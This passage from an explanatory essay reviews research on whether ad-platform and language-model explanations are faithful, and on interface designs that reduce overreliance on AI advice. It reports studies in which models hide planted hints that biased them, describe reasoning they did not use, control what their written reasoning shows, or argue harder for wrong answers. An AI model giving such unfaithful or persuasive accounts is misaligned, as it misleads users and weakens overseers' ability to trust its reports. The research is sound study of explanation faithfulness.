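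Sometimes the second part was untrue. The researchers ran 65 campaigns without choosing a location, but every explanation still suggested that the advertiser may want to reach people in or near the volunteer's location. Because of the word "may", Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading instead of incorrect, and they don't believe Facebook meant to mislead anyone. But a user who sees their own town in the explanation will naturally conclude that the advertiser picked it.

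Even a full list of the advertiser's choices would have only partly explained why a user saw an ad. Many advertisers compete to reach the same person, and Facebook's software runs an auction to decide which ad wins. The explanations left out the auction, so users couldn't learn from them why they saw one ad instead of another.

### Have the buttons changed?

In 2023, Facebook's parent company, Meta, added some information about its own part in choosing ads. Pavón (2023), in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, announced that the button would also summarise, by topic, how a user's activity on and off Facebook "may inform" the machine-learning models that choose ads. Meta later brought the change to Instagram, where it reached Reels, the short-video section, in April 2025. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, engineers at Meta, write that this was hard to build partly because the models use an extremely complex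 set of features and make connections that people wouldn't find intuitive.

It is also harder for outsiders to check. Researchers who place an ad know whom they targeted, but they don't know why Meta's models picked one of those people over another. If the button lists "cooking" as a topic, they can find out whether the user ever looked at recipes, but not whether that contributed to the user being shown the ad.

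In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) re-examined the explanations after this update. In early 2024, 201 people sent them 3,868 ads with the targeting information attached. Some of the ads were plainly local, such as property listings or events in a particular town. For 67% of these local ads, the advertiser had chosen only generic criteria such as age, gender, language and presence in the United States.

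Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta's newer tools are responsible. These use an AI system to find likely customers from people's past behaviour, so an advertiser no longer has to describe an audience. They couldn't confirm this because Meta doesn't reveal which ads use the tools. If they are right, the explanations have become less useful but no less accurate. The advertiser may have asked only for adults in the United States, and the reason the ad reached people in one town is in the model.

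The button is also supposed to help people decide which settings to change. Castleman and Korolova asked some participants to mark "See less" for ads about parenting or weight control, and found no significant reduction in those ads compared with people who didn't. But only 46 people did this for parenting and 28 for weight control, so the study may have missed a moderate effect. When ads on these topics kept appearing, most of the explanations were generic and didn't explain why.

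TikTok has a similar button, labeled "Why this video?". According to Social Media Today's report on its launch, users who tap it see a couple of reasons after the words "may include". Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested it with automated accounts whose every action they controlled. One account never commented on anything, yet TikTok's explanations for 34% of the videos it received included "You commented on similar videos".

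This method can detect a false reason only when it conflicts with what the account did. Someone who comments often might get the same message on equally bad grounds, and it would look plausible. Other reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation and gave users no information about themselves.

The 34% figure also applies only to the time it was measured. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier audits of how TikTok chooses videos and found that the results had changed considerably in about three years. Following an account had influenced recommendations most in the earlier audits, but by early 2025 the strongest influence was how long a user watched. They didn't test the explanations again, so TikTok may have fixed the false ones since. But its engineers would have to keep updating the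 explanations, because any change to the software may make an accurate one wrong.

### When a language model explains itself

Facebook and TikTok chose their explanations from a limited stock of phrases. A language model can write a new explanation for anything, including its own answers, and the timing of that explanation matters a great deal.

Suppose a lender asks a language model to estimate an applicant's risk. The model may write out its reasoning before giving a figure. It produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so the reasoning can affect the figure, although the model might give the same figure without it. If the lender gets the figure first and then asks why, the model writes its justification with the figure already in the conversation, so the justification can't have influenced the figure. Researchers can also trace the calculations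 inside the model instead of relying on the model's own account.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives an example in which the justification and the trace did not match. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and answered 95 without writing any steps. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

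To trace the calculation, they built a stand-in for the model out of simpler parts, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then followed which parts influenced which. They found two paths working at the same time, neither of which carried a one. One path estimated the size of the sum, a little over 90. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5.

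It takes both paths to determine the answer. If the rough estimate narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

The model described a valid way to add the numbers, but it had used a different one. Anthropic's researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from human-written explanations, but had to develop its own method of adding during training. If they had asked it to write out the steps before answering, it could have written down the carried 1 and used it, and the same description might have been accurate.

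The trace relies on a stand-in that only approximates the model, and the researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpreting even a short prompt could take them hours, so they couldn't have offered traces to everyone who clicks a "why?" button.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can check more quickly whether an explanation is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that an expert prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, so an explanation that covers only the merits of C leaves out the main reason.

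Models often give explanations that don't match what they did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the text they write before answering. When researchers asked for an explanation, the models generally rationalised their choice without mentioning what had biased it. People also do this. In experiments that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. Recent language models have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows, so a trace that shows no hidden influence is weaker evidence than it used to be that there was none.

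But a hint is an unusual kind of influence. A model might leave out that it copied an answer and still describe its reasoning accurately when there was nothing to copy. The test also stops working as models improve, because a model that ignores hints has no copying to disclose, so it could pass every time without anyone learning how it chooses its answers.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

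*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of a decision helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. The explanation should help if it describes how the model made the decision. The test doesn't depend on tricking the model.

Researchers gave 18 language models short descriptions of people and asked for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Each model also explained its answer. Other language models then read a description of a second person, who differed from the first in at most two respects, and predicted the original model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

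The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

Score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, they gained 10 points out of a possible 30, so the score is 33%. A score of 100% means the explanations made the predictions perfect, and a negative score means the explanations made them worse.

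Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to a gain of 4 to 11 percentage points in the predictors' accuracy. Even the best explanations left about two thirds of the predictors' mistakes uncorrected. Among small models, the larger ones tended to score higher, but the leading commercial models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed no such trend.

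Some explanations were badly misleading. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, on the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle, though reasonable, applied equally to both cases, so it can't have decided the first.

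Unlike this example, most of the misleading explanations didn't appear to hide a bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex or race made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

Prediction is a sensible test because users often want to know what a system will do next, but an explanation can pass it without being faithful. For example, Claude's explanation that it adds 37 and 59 by carrying the one is false, yet someone who believed it would correctly predict that Claude would answer 96.

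### Before or after the answer?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared reasoning written before an answer with justifications written after it. They found no sign that the reasoning revealed more, even though only the earlier text could have influenced the answer.

The test used yes-or-no questions that take some general knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. A judge saw the model's answer and had to predict its answer to a variation, for instance about a sports car. When the judge was a weaker language model, its predictions improved by 30 percentage points on average if it also saw reasoning the model wrote before answering, and by 32 if it saw a justification written afterward. For a stronger judge, the gains were 15 and 16 points.

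These gains may be larger than they would be for a user who always has to guess. The judges could decline to predict, and on one set of questions the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The measure therefore probably counts a declined prediction as a failure, so part of the improvement could come from judges attempting more questions.

Both kinds of text also tend to include facts that help with the next question, such as the speed the model gives for a cheetah. A judge can use these facts whether or not the rest describes how the model reached its answer. This would explain why the timing made so little difference here, though timing could still matter for a calculation with many steps.

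Hong and Roth also had people predict how a "robot", which was really GPT-4, would answer 50 questions with seven variations each. Explanations improved these predictions too, but people saw the explanations only in a second phase, so practice or second thoughts may account for some of the gain.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests models' counterfactual explanations of their own predictions by checking whether the suggested change alters the prediction. A user can run a simple version of this test without help. If a lender's assistant says that a smaller loan would have changed its assessment, the lender can enter the smaller loan in a new conversation and check whether the assessment changes. The lender would have to try both loan amounts a few times because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can give different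 answers to the same question.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

A model that explains itself well may have some access to its own workings, or its explanation may just be a good guess. Someone with no access to the model could also guess that a bad credit report raised a person's risk estimate. *From Plausible to Actionable* repeats the sceptical argument that a model produces its explanations by the same process as its predictions and has no separate information about how that process went.

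The opposing view is the privileged access hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines this as the claim that a language model can, with the right prompting or training, use information about its internal workings that others couldn't reliably recover from its behaviour. A fair test has to compare the model with an outsider who has seen the same behaviour.

Mayne and colleagues asked other models to explain the original model's answers. They used only models that had given the same answers, so none had to explain an answer it wouldn't have given. The predictors still did better with the original model's explanation, even when the other model was stronger.

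Other comparisons have found no real advantage in self-reports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Models were no better at working out their own temperature than that of other models. In an earlier experiment, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that the apparent advantage of self-reports in that experiment came largely from similarity between models. Similarity could also explain part of Mayne's result. A model may explain itself well in the way that a close colleague could explain a lender's decisions, because they were trained to think alike.

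Training can make self-reports more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly assigned weights. In choosing a home, for example, one attribute might count three times as much as another. The researchers then asked each model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighted each attribute. The reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove the models' choices. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for choices on topics those examples hadn't covered.

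The models couldn't have worked out the weights by common sense, because the weights were random. Untrained versions of the same models guessed them no better than chance. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, raising correlations from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.7.

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how the models produced their reports. They may have been monitoring how they made each choice, or the training may have taught them a fact about themselves that they could look up, as a person might know they are impatient without noticing it at the time. Either would do for a user who only wants an accurate report. But a stored fact could go out of date when a company retrains the model, and it wouldn't help explain a decision the model made in an unusual way.

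*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to describe internal activity that researchers have measured, including what individual features respond to. After the same training, models explained their own internals better than other models did. Among those other models, the ones more similar to the model being explained did better.

In principle, a model with this training could give written answers that are as convenient as ordinary ones but closer to a trace. In the addition example, it might report the rough estimate and the last digit. The researchers can check such descriptions against measurements during training, which they can't do with an ordinary justification. But a user would still receive a paragraph of text and be no better able to check it than before.

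### What a convincing answer does to the person asking

Most people who ask a chatbot "why?" probably want to know why its answer is right, and chatbots usually give reasons without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how these reasons affect people. They use "explanation" to mean the supporting details in an answer, which may have nothing to do with how the model produced the answer.

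In one study, researchers gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an AI system called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared. Half the answers were wrong, and participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

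| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Would ask a follow-up when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 26% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them tell the difference, since people with sources accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. (Agreement with bare wrong answers was so high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

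The last column matters most for an interface that depends on people asking questions. An explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask anything further about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. Participants didn't see replies to their questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking would have helped them.

These results don't show that chatbots should stop giving reasons. Accepting Theta's answers looks especially foolish because it was right only half the time. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 72% of the questions right with explanations, 69% with sources, 74% with both, and 63% with bare answers. Explanations would then help overall, but they would still make the remaining errors harder to catch.

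Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would put the share at just under half. When an explanation contradicted itself, 70% of people still agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three questions, so some of this difference may come from the questions themselves.

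Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. Even when people clicked, they correctly answered only 37% of the questions that Theta had got wrong, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may be because people who check sources are more careful in general. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the ones a chatbot links to.

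Kim and colleagues had first watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely. After answering three questions with its help, participants tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was probably wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, their final answer was the same. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8. Some of the extra confidence came from checking sources, but some came from seeing ChatGPT repeat its answer several times, which is poor evidence because each repetition comes from the same system.

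The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a study called *Persuasion Bombing*, in which professionals questioned an AI system's output to check it. The system could respond by pushing back and arguing harder for its answer. This might also have affected the people in the loan experiment who questioned a model through GPT-4 and rarely kept their own correct answers, though nobody tested that.

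If the model's answer is correct, a user who doubts it needs to hear the best defence of it. But a language model can write a good defence of a wrong answer almost as easily. Kim and colleagues produced their misleading explanations just by asking ChatGPT why the incorrect answer was correct.

Language models can also be too quick to change an answer. Kim and colleagues cite many studies in which models did so when a user challenged them, and some of the 16 people using ChatGPT saw the same thing. A lender who objects to a 70% estimate might therefore get a more forceful argument for 70%, or an apology and a figure of 40%, and neither reply would show whether the applicant is likely to repay.

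## What helps people notice that they do not understand?

People in the zipper experiments discovered the gap in their understanding when they tried to explain the mechanism and couldn't. Several AI interface designs try to help users make a similar discovery by having them do more of the thinking. A better-worded answer is unlikely to show a lender what they have failed to understand.

These designs might improve people's understanding of a system, help them tell its good advice from its bad, or just make them more cautious. Caution is easy to mistake for the other two, because in an experiment with a lot of wrong advice, people who reject more advice, whether good or bad, will do well.

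### Making people commit, wait or ask

Doctors sometimes use checklists, or pause before settling on a diagnosis, to avoid jumping to conclusions. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with AI advice. In one version, people chose an answer before seeing the advice and could then change it. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw the advice and its explanation only after clicking a button.

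The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and listed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the system overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

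| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance by about a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy. When the system was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people without any AI. Judging from the averages, when the system was right, they found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. They became somewhat more selective about which advice to follow, but good advice was three times as common as bad, so the small loss when the system was right offset most of the large gain when it was wrong.

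The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so it isn't clear whether a button works better than a delay. That button also hid the advice, whereas a "why?" button next to a 70% estimate hides only the explanation, so the lender sees the number before clicking.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, though, the ratings differed little. Trust was 3.7 out of 5 with forcing and 3.9 without, and willingness to use the system often was 3.6 and 3.8. Neither difference was significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex. The main evidence for a trade-off is that people tended to catch more of the system's mistakes with designs they liked and trusted less, but catching those mistakes is itself a good reason to trust the system less.

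The researchers also worry that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking and already do better at the task. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among these people and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop wasn't statistically significant. Yet when the system was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient about three times as often with forcing as without it. The groups differed more clearly when they also had to pick the best replacement. Only the people who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

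### Giving the reasons without the recommendation

An interface can also withhold its recommendation and give only a relevant fact, so that users have to work out the answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn more this way. Participants had to say which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. The quiz covered eight facts, such as that avocados are a major source of fat. For each fact, participants answered one question before getting any help, one with help and one afterwards.

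Each of three experiments tested a different kind of AI help. For comparison, participants answered some questions without AI and then found out whether they were right, with or without a reason. The table shows how much of the possible improvement they made between the first question and the last. Someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 50%.

| AI help | Learning with this help | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" with a reason |
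|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 21% | 19% | 33% |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 12% | 16% | 35% |
| Explanation only | 34% | 14% | 32% |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they were available, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught people more than being told whether they were right. A replication confirmed this. Committing to an answer first didn't help people learn, even though it had reduced overreliance in the carbohydrate experiment. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that committing first may make people think harder about what they already know without making them take in what the AI adds.

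However, participants learned about avocados, not about the AI system, which was always right. The display also drew more attention to the explanation when there was no recommendation. The quiz took only about six minutes, so the learning may not have lasted.

Withholding the recommendation worked less well when the model was often wrong. In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people sorted houses into low, medium and high prices with help from a model that was wrong about half of the houses. People who saw only the model's reasons agreed with 54% of its wrong answers, compared with 74% for people who also saw its recommendation. But they also disagreed with 41% of its right answers, compared with 18%, and their decisions were no better overall.

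Another 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw only the reasons often ignored them, apparently because they couldn't tell which price the reasons supported. A reason such as "Avocados are a major source of fat" leads almost directly to an answer, but a lender who learns only that the credit report mattered a lot would find it much harder to work out the estimate.

### Turning explanations into questions

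An interface can phrase a claim as a question. For example, *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) turns the claim that a patient has the flu because of a headache into "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" A reader can accept the claim without thinking, but may notice when considering the question that headaches have other causes.

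Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Those who got questions from an AI system recognised flawed statements better than those who got ordinary explanations or no feedback, even though the system giving explanations was always correct. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

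This is good evidence that questions can improve reasoning, but participants could find the flaw just by thinking about the statement in front of them. Suppose an interface asks a lender, "If an applicant has a bad credit report, does it follow that the model will rate them as high risk?" It doesn't follow in the earlier two-feature model, because an applicant with a second earner gets 20% regardless of their credit report. The lender couldn't work this out by logic alone, but the question might still make them realise that they don't know, as long as the interface then lets them check.

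Someone also has to decide which questions to ask. Fischer and colleagues propose drawing them from the explanation, for example by asking whether a factor that the model used is relevant. They discussed the idea with five medical and educational researchers but left testing it to future work.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster, whereas Miller's evaluative AI is meant to resemble Prudence. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though choosing between imaginary friends is quite different from using software when busy.

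The proposal for evaluative AI draws on research into how experts decide. They tend to narrow the options by intuition, then look for evidence about each one that remains, and good decision makers look for evidence both for and against. A recommendation can cut this process short by fixing the user's attention on one option. A contrastive explanation may not help, because it presents the case for the system's choice and against the alternatives. Evaluative AI instead presents evidence for and against each option the user wants to consider.

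Le and colleagues built such a system for house prices with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature x, it is

w = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of past borrowers who defaulted had a bad credit report, compared with 20% of those who repaid. A bad report is three times as likely among defaulters, so its weight in favour of default is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. If 32% of all borrowers default, the odds of default are 32 to 68. A bad report triples them to 96 to 68, which is a 59% chance. If the features are independent among defaulters and among those who repaid, the system can add up their weights.

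People who saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, without a recommendation, agreed with 53% of the model's wrong answers. People who saw its recommendation and the evidence for it agreed with 74%. The first group also gave better probability estimates and took no longer, but they rejected more of the model's right answers (24%, compared with 18%). Some of them noticed that the evidence for two prices was about equally strong, which a single recommendation hides.

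The model was wrong half the time, though, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. If people behaved the same way with a better model, showing its recommendation would lead to fewer mistakes once the model was right more than about three quarters of the time. Evidence can also mislead people when it is shown without a recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw that evidence chose medium.

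Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result with evidence on demand. 375 people estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One of the five groups could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. Only 63% of that group opened both every time. Their estimates were the least accurate, though the differences between groups weren't significant, and they took about ten seconds longer per stranger than people without AI.

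When participants described how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the strangers, such as their age or education, compared with 55% of those with the buttons. Kornowicz suggests that the participants with the buttons may have handed some of the thinking over to the system, which evaluative AI is supposed to prevent. But they may just have described the system instead of the facts it showed them, and each person made only four judgements.

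Fischer and colleagues describe an experiment in which evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve doctors' accuracy but made them more confident in their final decisions.

Even when accuracy stays the same, people may be making different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. They separated people's ability to spot a theme from how much evidence they wanted before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes that someone accepts and F is the share of false ones, then

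ability = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose one lender flags 50% of future defaulters and 7% of people who will repay, and another flags 69% and 16%. Both have an ability of about 1.5, but the second has a much lower threshold (0.25 instead of 0.75) and will turn away more good borrowers.

Recommendations lowered people's thresholds for saying yes by 0.2 to 0.3 on average, whereas people who explored the evidence without a recommendation had thresholds close to those of people without AI. The people who explored the evidence were also the slowest, taking 48 seconds per decision compared with 29 for people who got only a recommendation. The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, may have been more sensible, because people without AI were very reluctant to say yes. Which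 threshold is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

In these experiments, evaluative AI sometimes helped people keep their own judgement. Participants didn't have to predict what the AI would do, so the results can't show whether they understood it any better.

### Adding a second explanation

People often read things into an explanation that it doesn't contain, as when participants assumed that a chart of important features also showed whether each feature raised or lowered the risk. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each explanation with another that supplies the missing information people are most likely to guess wrong. The designer chooses which gap to fill because listing everything an explanation leaves out would overwhelm users.

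In one example, a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual explanation then shows that the smallest change that would alter the prediction is to lower blood pressure and exercise more. On its own, this might suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, so each explanation corrects the mistaken conclusion a patient might draw from the other.

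The second explanation should add something new, perhaps at a different level of detail, without much repetition. It also needs enough in common with the first for people to connect the two. Xuan and colleagues write the gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with X. This is more a way of organising the idea than a working measure, since how much information a chart conveys depends on who is reading it.

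Xuan and colleagues left user studies for future work, and one of their rules already looks doubtful. As an example of two explanations that people would struggle to connect, they give a counterfactual about one person and a ranking of features across everyone. But *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which that combination improved people's understanding.

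Bove and colleagues also warn that people may reject explanations that seem to contradict each other. In the two-feature model, a bad credit report gets 18 points, but a clean one would lower the estimate by 48. A lender who sees both numbers might realise they had misunderstood the 18 points, or might decide that the software is broken.

### Predicting the model and seeing the score

The loan website could turn researchers' prediction tests into a regular exercise by asking lenders to predict each of the model's estimates before they see it, and then keeping score. Lenders would find out immediately whether they predicted the estimate correctly, whereas it may take years to find out whether a borrower repays.

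Participants in Chromik's loan experiment lowered their ratings of their own understanding after seeing their test results. A score can therefore make people more modest, but this doesn't show that they understand more. The best evidence that feedback also teaches people comes from the nutrition experiments. When people answered a question and then learned whether they were right and why, they made about a third of the possible improvement. When they answered first and then saw the same reason as part of the AI's advice, they made only 12% of it. People may pay more attention to a verdict on their answer than to a suggestion they can ignore, or they may have trusted the feedback more because it didn't come from an AI. If the verdict is what matters, telling people "You predicted 40%, and the model gave 70%" should work better than giving them another paragraph of explanation.

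That evidence is about food, and predicting a model's outputs may not improve the decisions people make with its help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that asking people to predict an AI's output is a strong form of cognitive forcing, because they have to pay attention to the AI. They cite the earlier *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) as evidence that results from such tasks may not carry over to real decisions. A lender could predict a model's outputs well in an exercise and then stop thinking about the model when deciding on a loan.

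The website would also need to include cases where common sense gives the wrong answer. Otherwise, a high score could be mistaken for understanding that the lender doesn't have.

### An interface that combines these ideas

Suppose the loan website uses the two-feature model, and a lender is looking at an applicant who has a bad credit report and borrows alone. The website could go through six steps:

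| Step | What happens | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | The lender predicts that the model will say 40%. | Committing to one's own decision first reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. They didn't have people predict the AI's answer. |
| See the output | The model says 68%. | Seeing test results lowered people's self-ratings in Chromik's experiment, but it had no comparison group. |
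| Name the surprise | The lender writes, "I didn't think the credit report would matter so much." | The evidence is indirect. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise study, explanations that addressed a likely mistake taught people more, but those that addressed their own choice didn't clearly do so. |
| Ask | The website lists 18 points for the credit report and 18 for borrowing alone. | Choosing questions from a list worked better than reading a report in Mindlin's experiment. |
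| Predict a changed case | The website adds a second earner. The lender takes off 18 points and predicts 50%. | Mindlin's participants practised on changed cases, but both groups did so, which means the experiment can't show whether it helped. |
| See the result | The model says 20%, and the website explains that a bad report matters only for people who borrow alone. | Feedback with a reason taught people about nutrition in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, but they didn't test it on a model. |

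None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, and the steps might not work as well together as they do separately.

The website has to choose the changed case well, because whether people notice their mistake depends mostly on that choice. It could look for the change where adding or subtracting the listed points gives the worst prediction, as adding a second earner does here. A random change, such as a slightly different loan, might have confirmed the lender's mistaken rule. The website could also keep a separate score for cases like this, where common sense or a quick reading of the list would give the wrong prediction.

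Even a lender who predicts the model's estimates perfectly wouldn't know whether they are right. To help the lender find out, the website could sometimes use old loans, ask the lender to give their own estimate and predict the model's, and then reveal whether the borrower repaid. Otherwise the lender might adopt the model's mistakes while learning to predict it.

### Would people put up with it?

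The obvious objection is that lenders want to make loans and don't want to be quizzed first. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. The mild dislike in Buçinca's carbohydrate experiment probably understates the problem, because participants were paid to finish, whereas a lender can switch to another website. But if the extra steps are optional, people will skip them, as more than a third of Kornowicz's participants sometimes did. The theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit also predicts this, since someone who feels that they understand sees little to gain from a test.

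One answer is to save the effort for decisions where it matters. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where software predicts it would substantially improve the decision. The prediction would be based on how uncertain the AI is and how much the user enjoys thinking. If the six steps took two minutes, doing them for all 200 applications in a week would take almost seven hours, while doing them for one application in 20 would take 20 minutes.

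It is hard to choose which 20th of the applications to test lenders on. If the website tests them only when the model is uncertain, it will miss the model's confident mistakes. Testing them only on large loans would miss mistakes that are small individually but affect many people, such as a bias against certain applicants. A sensible compromise might be to test them on every very large loan, some uncertain estimates and a few applications picked at random.

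The website could also give lenders most of the tests in their first week. What they learn about how the model combines credit reports and second incomes should help with later applications, so they wouldn't need to repeat the exercise each time. After the first week, an occasional test could check whether they still remember, and the website could repeat the full exercise whenever its developers retrain the model.
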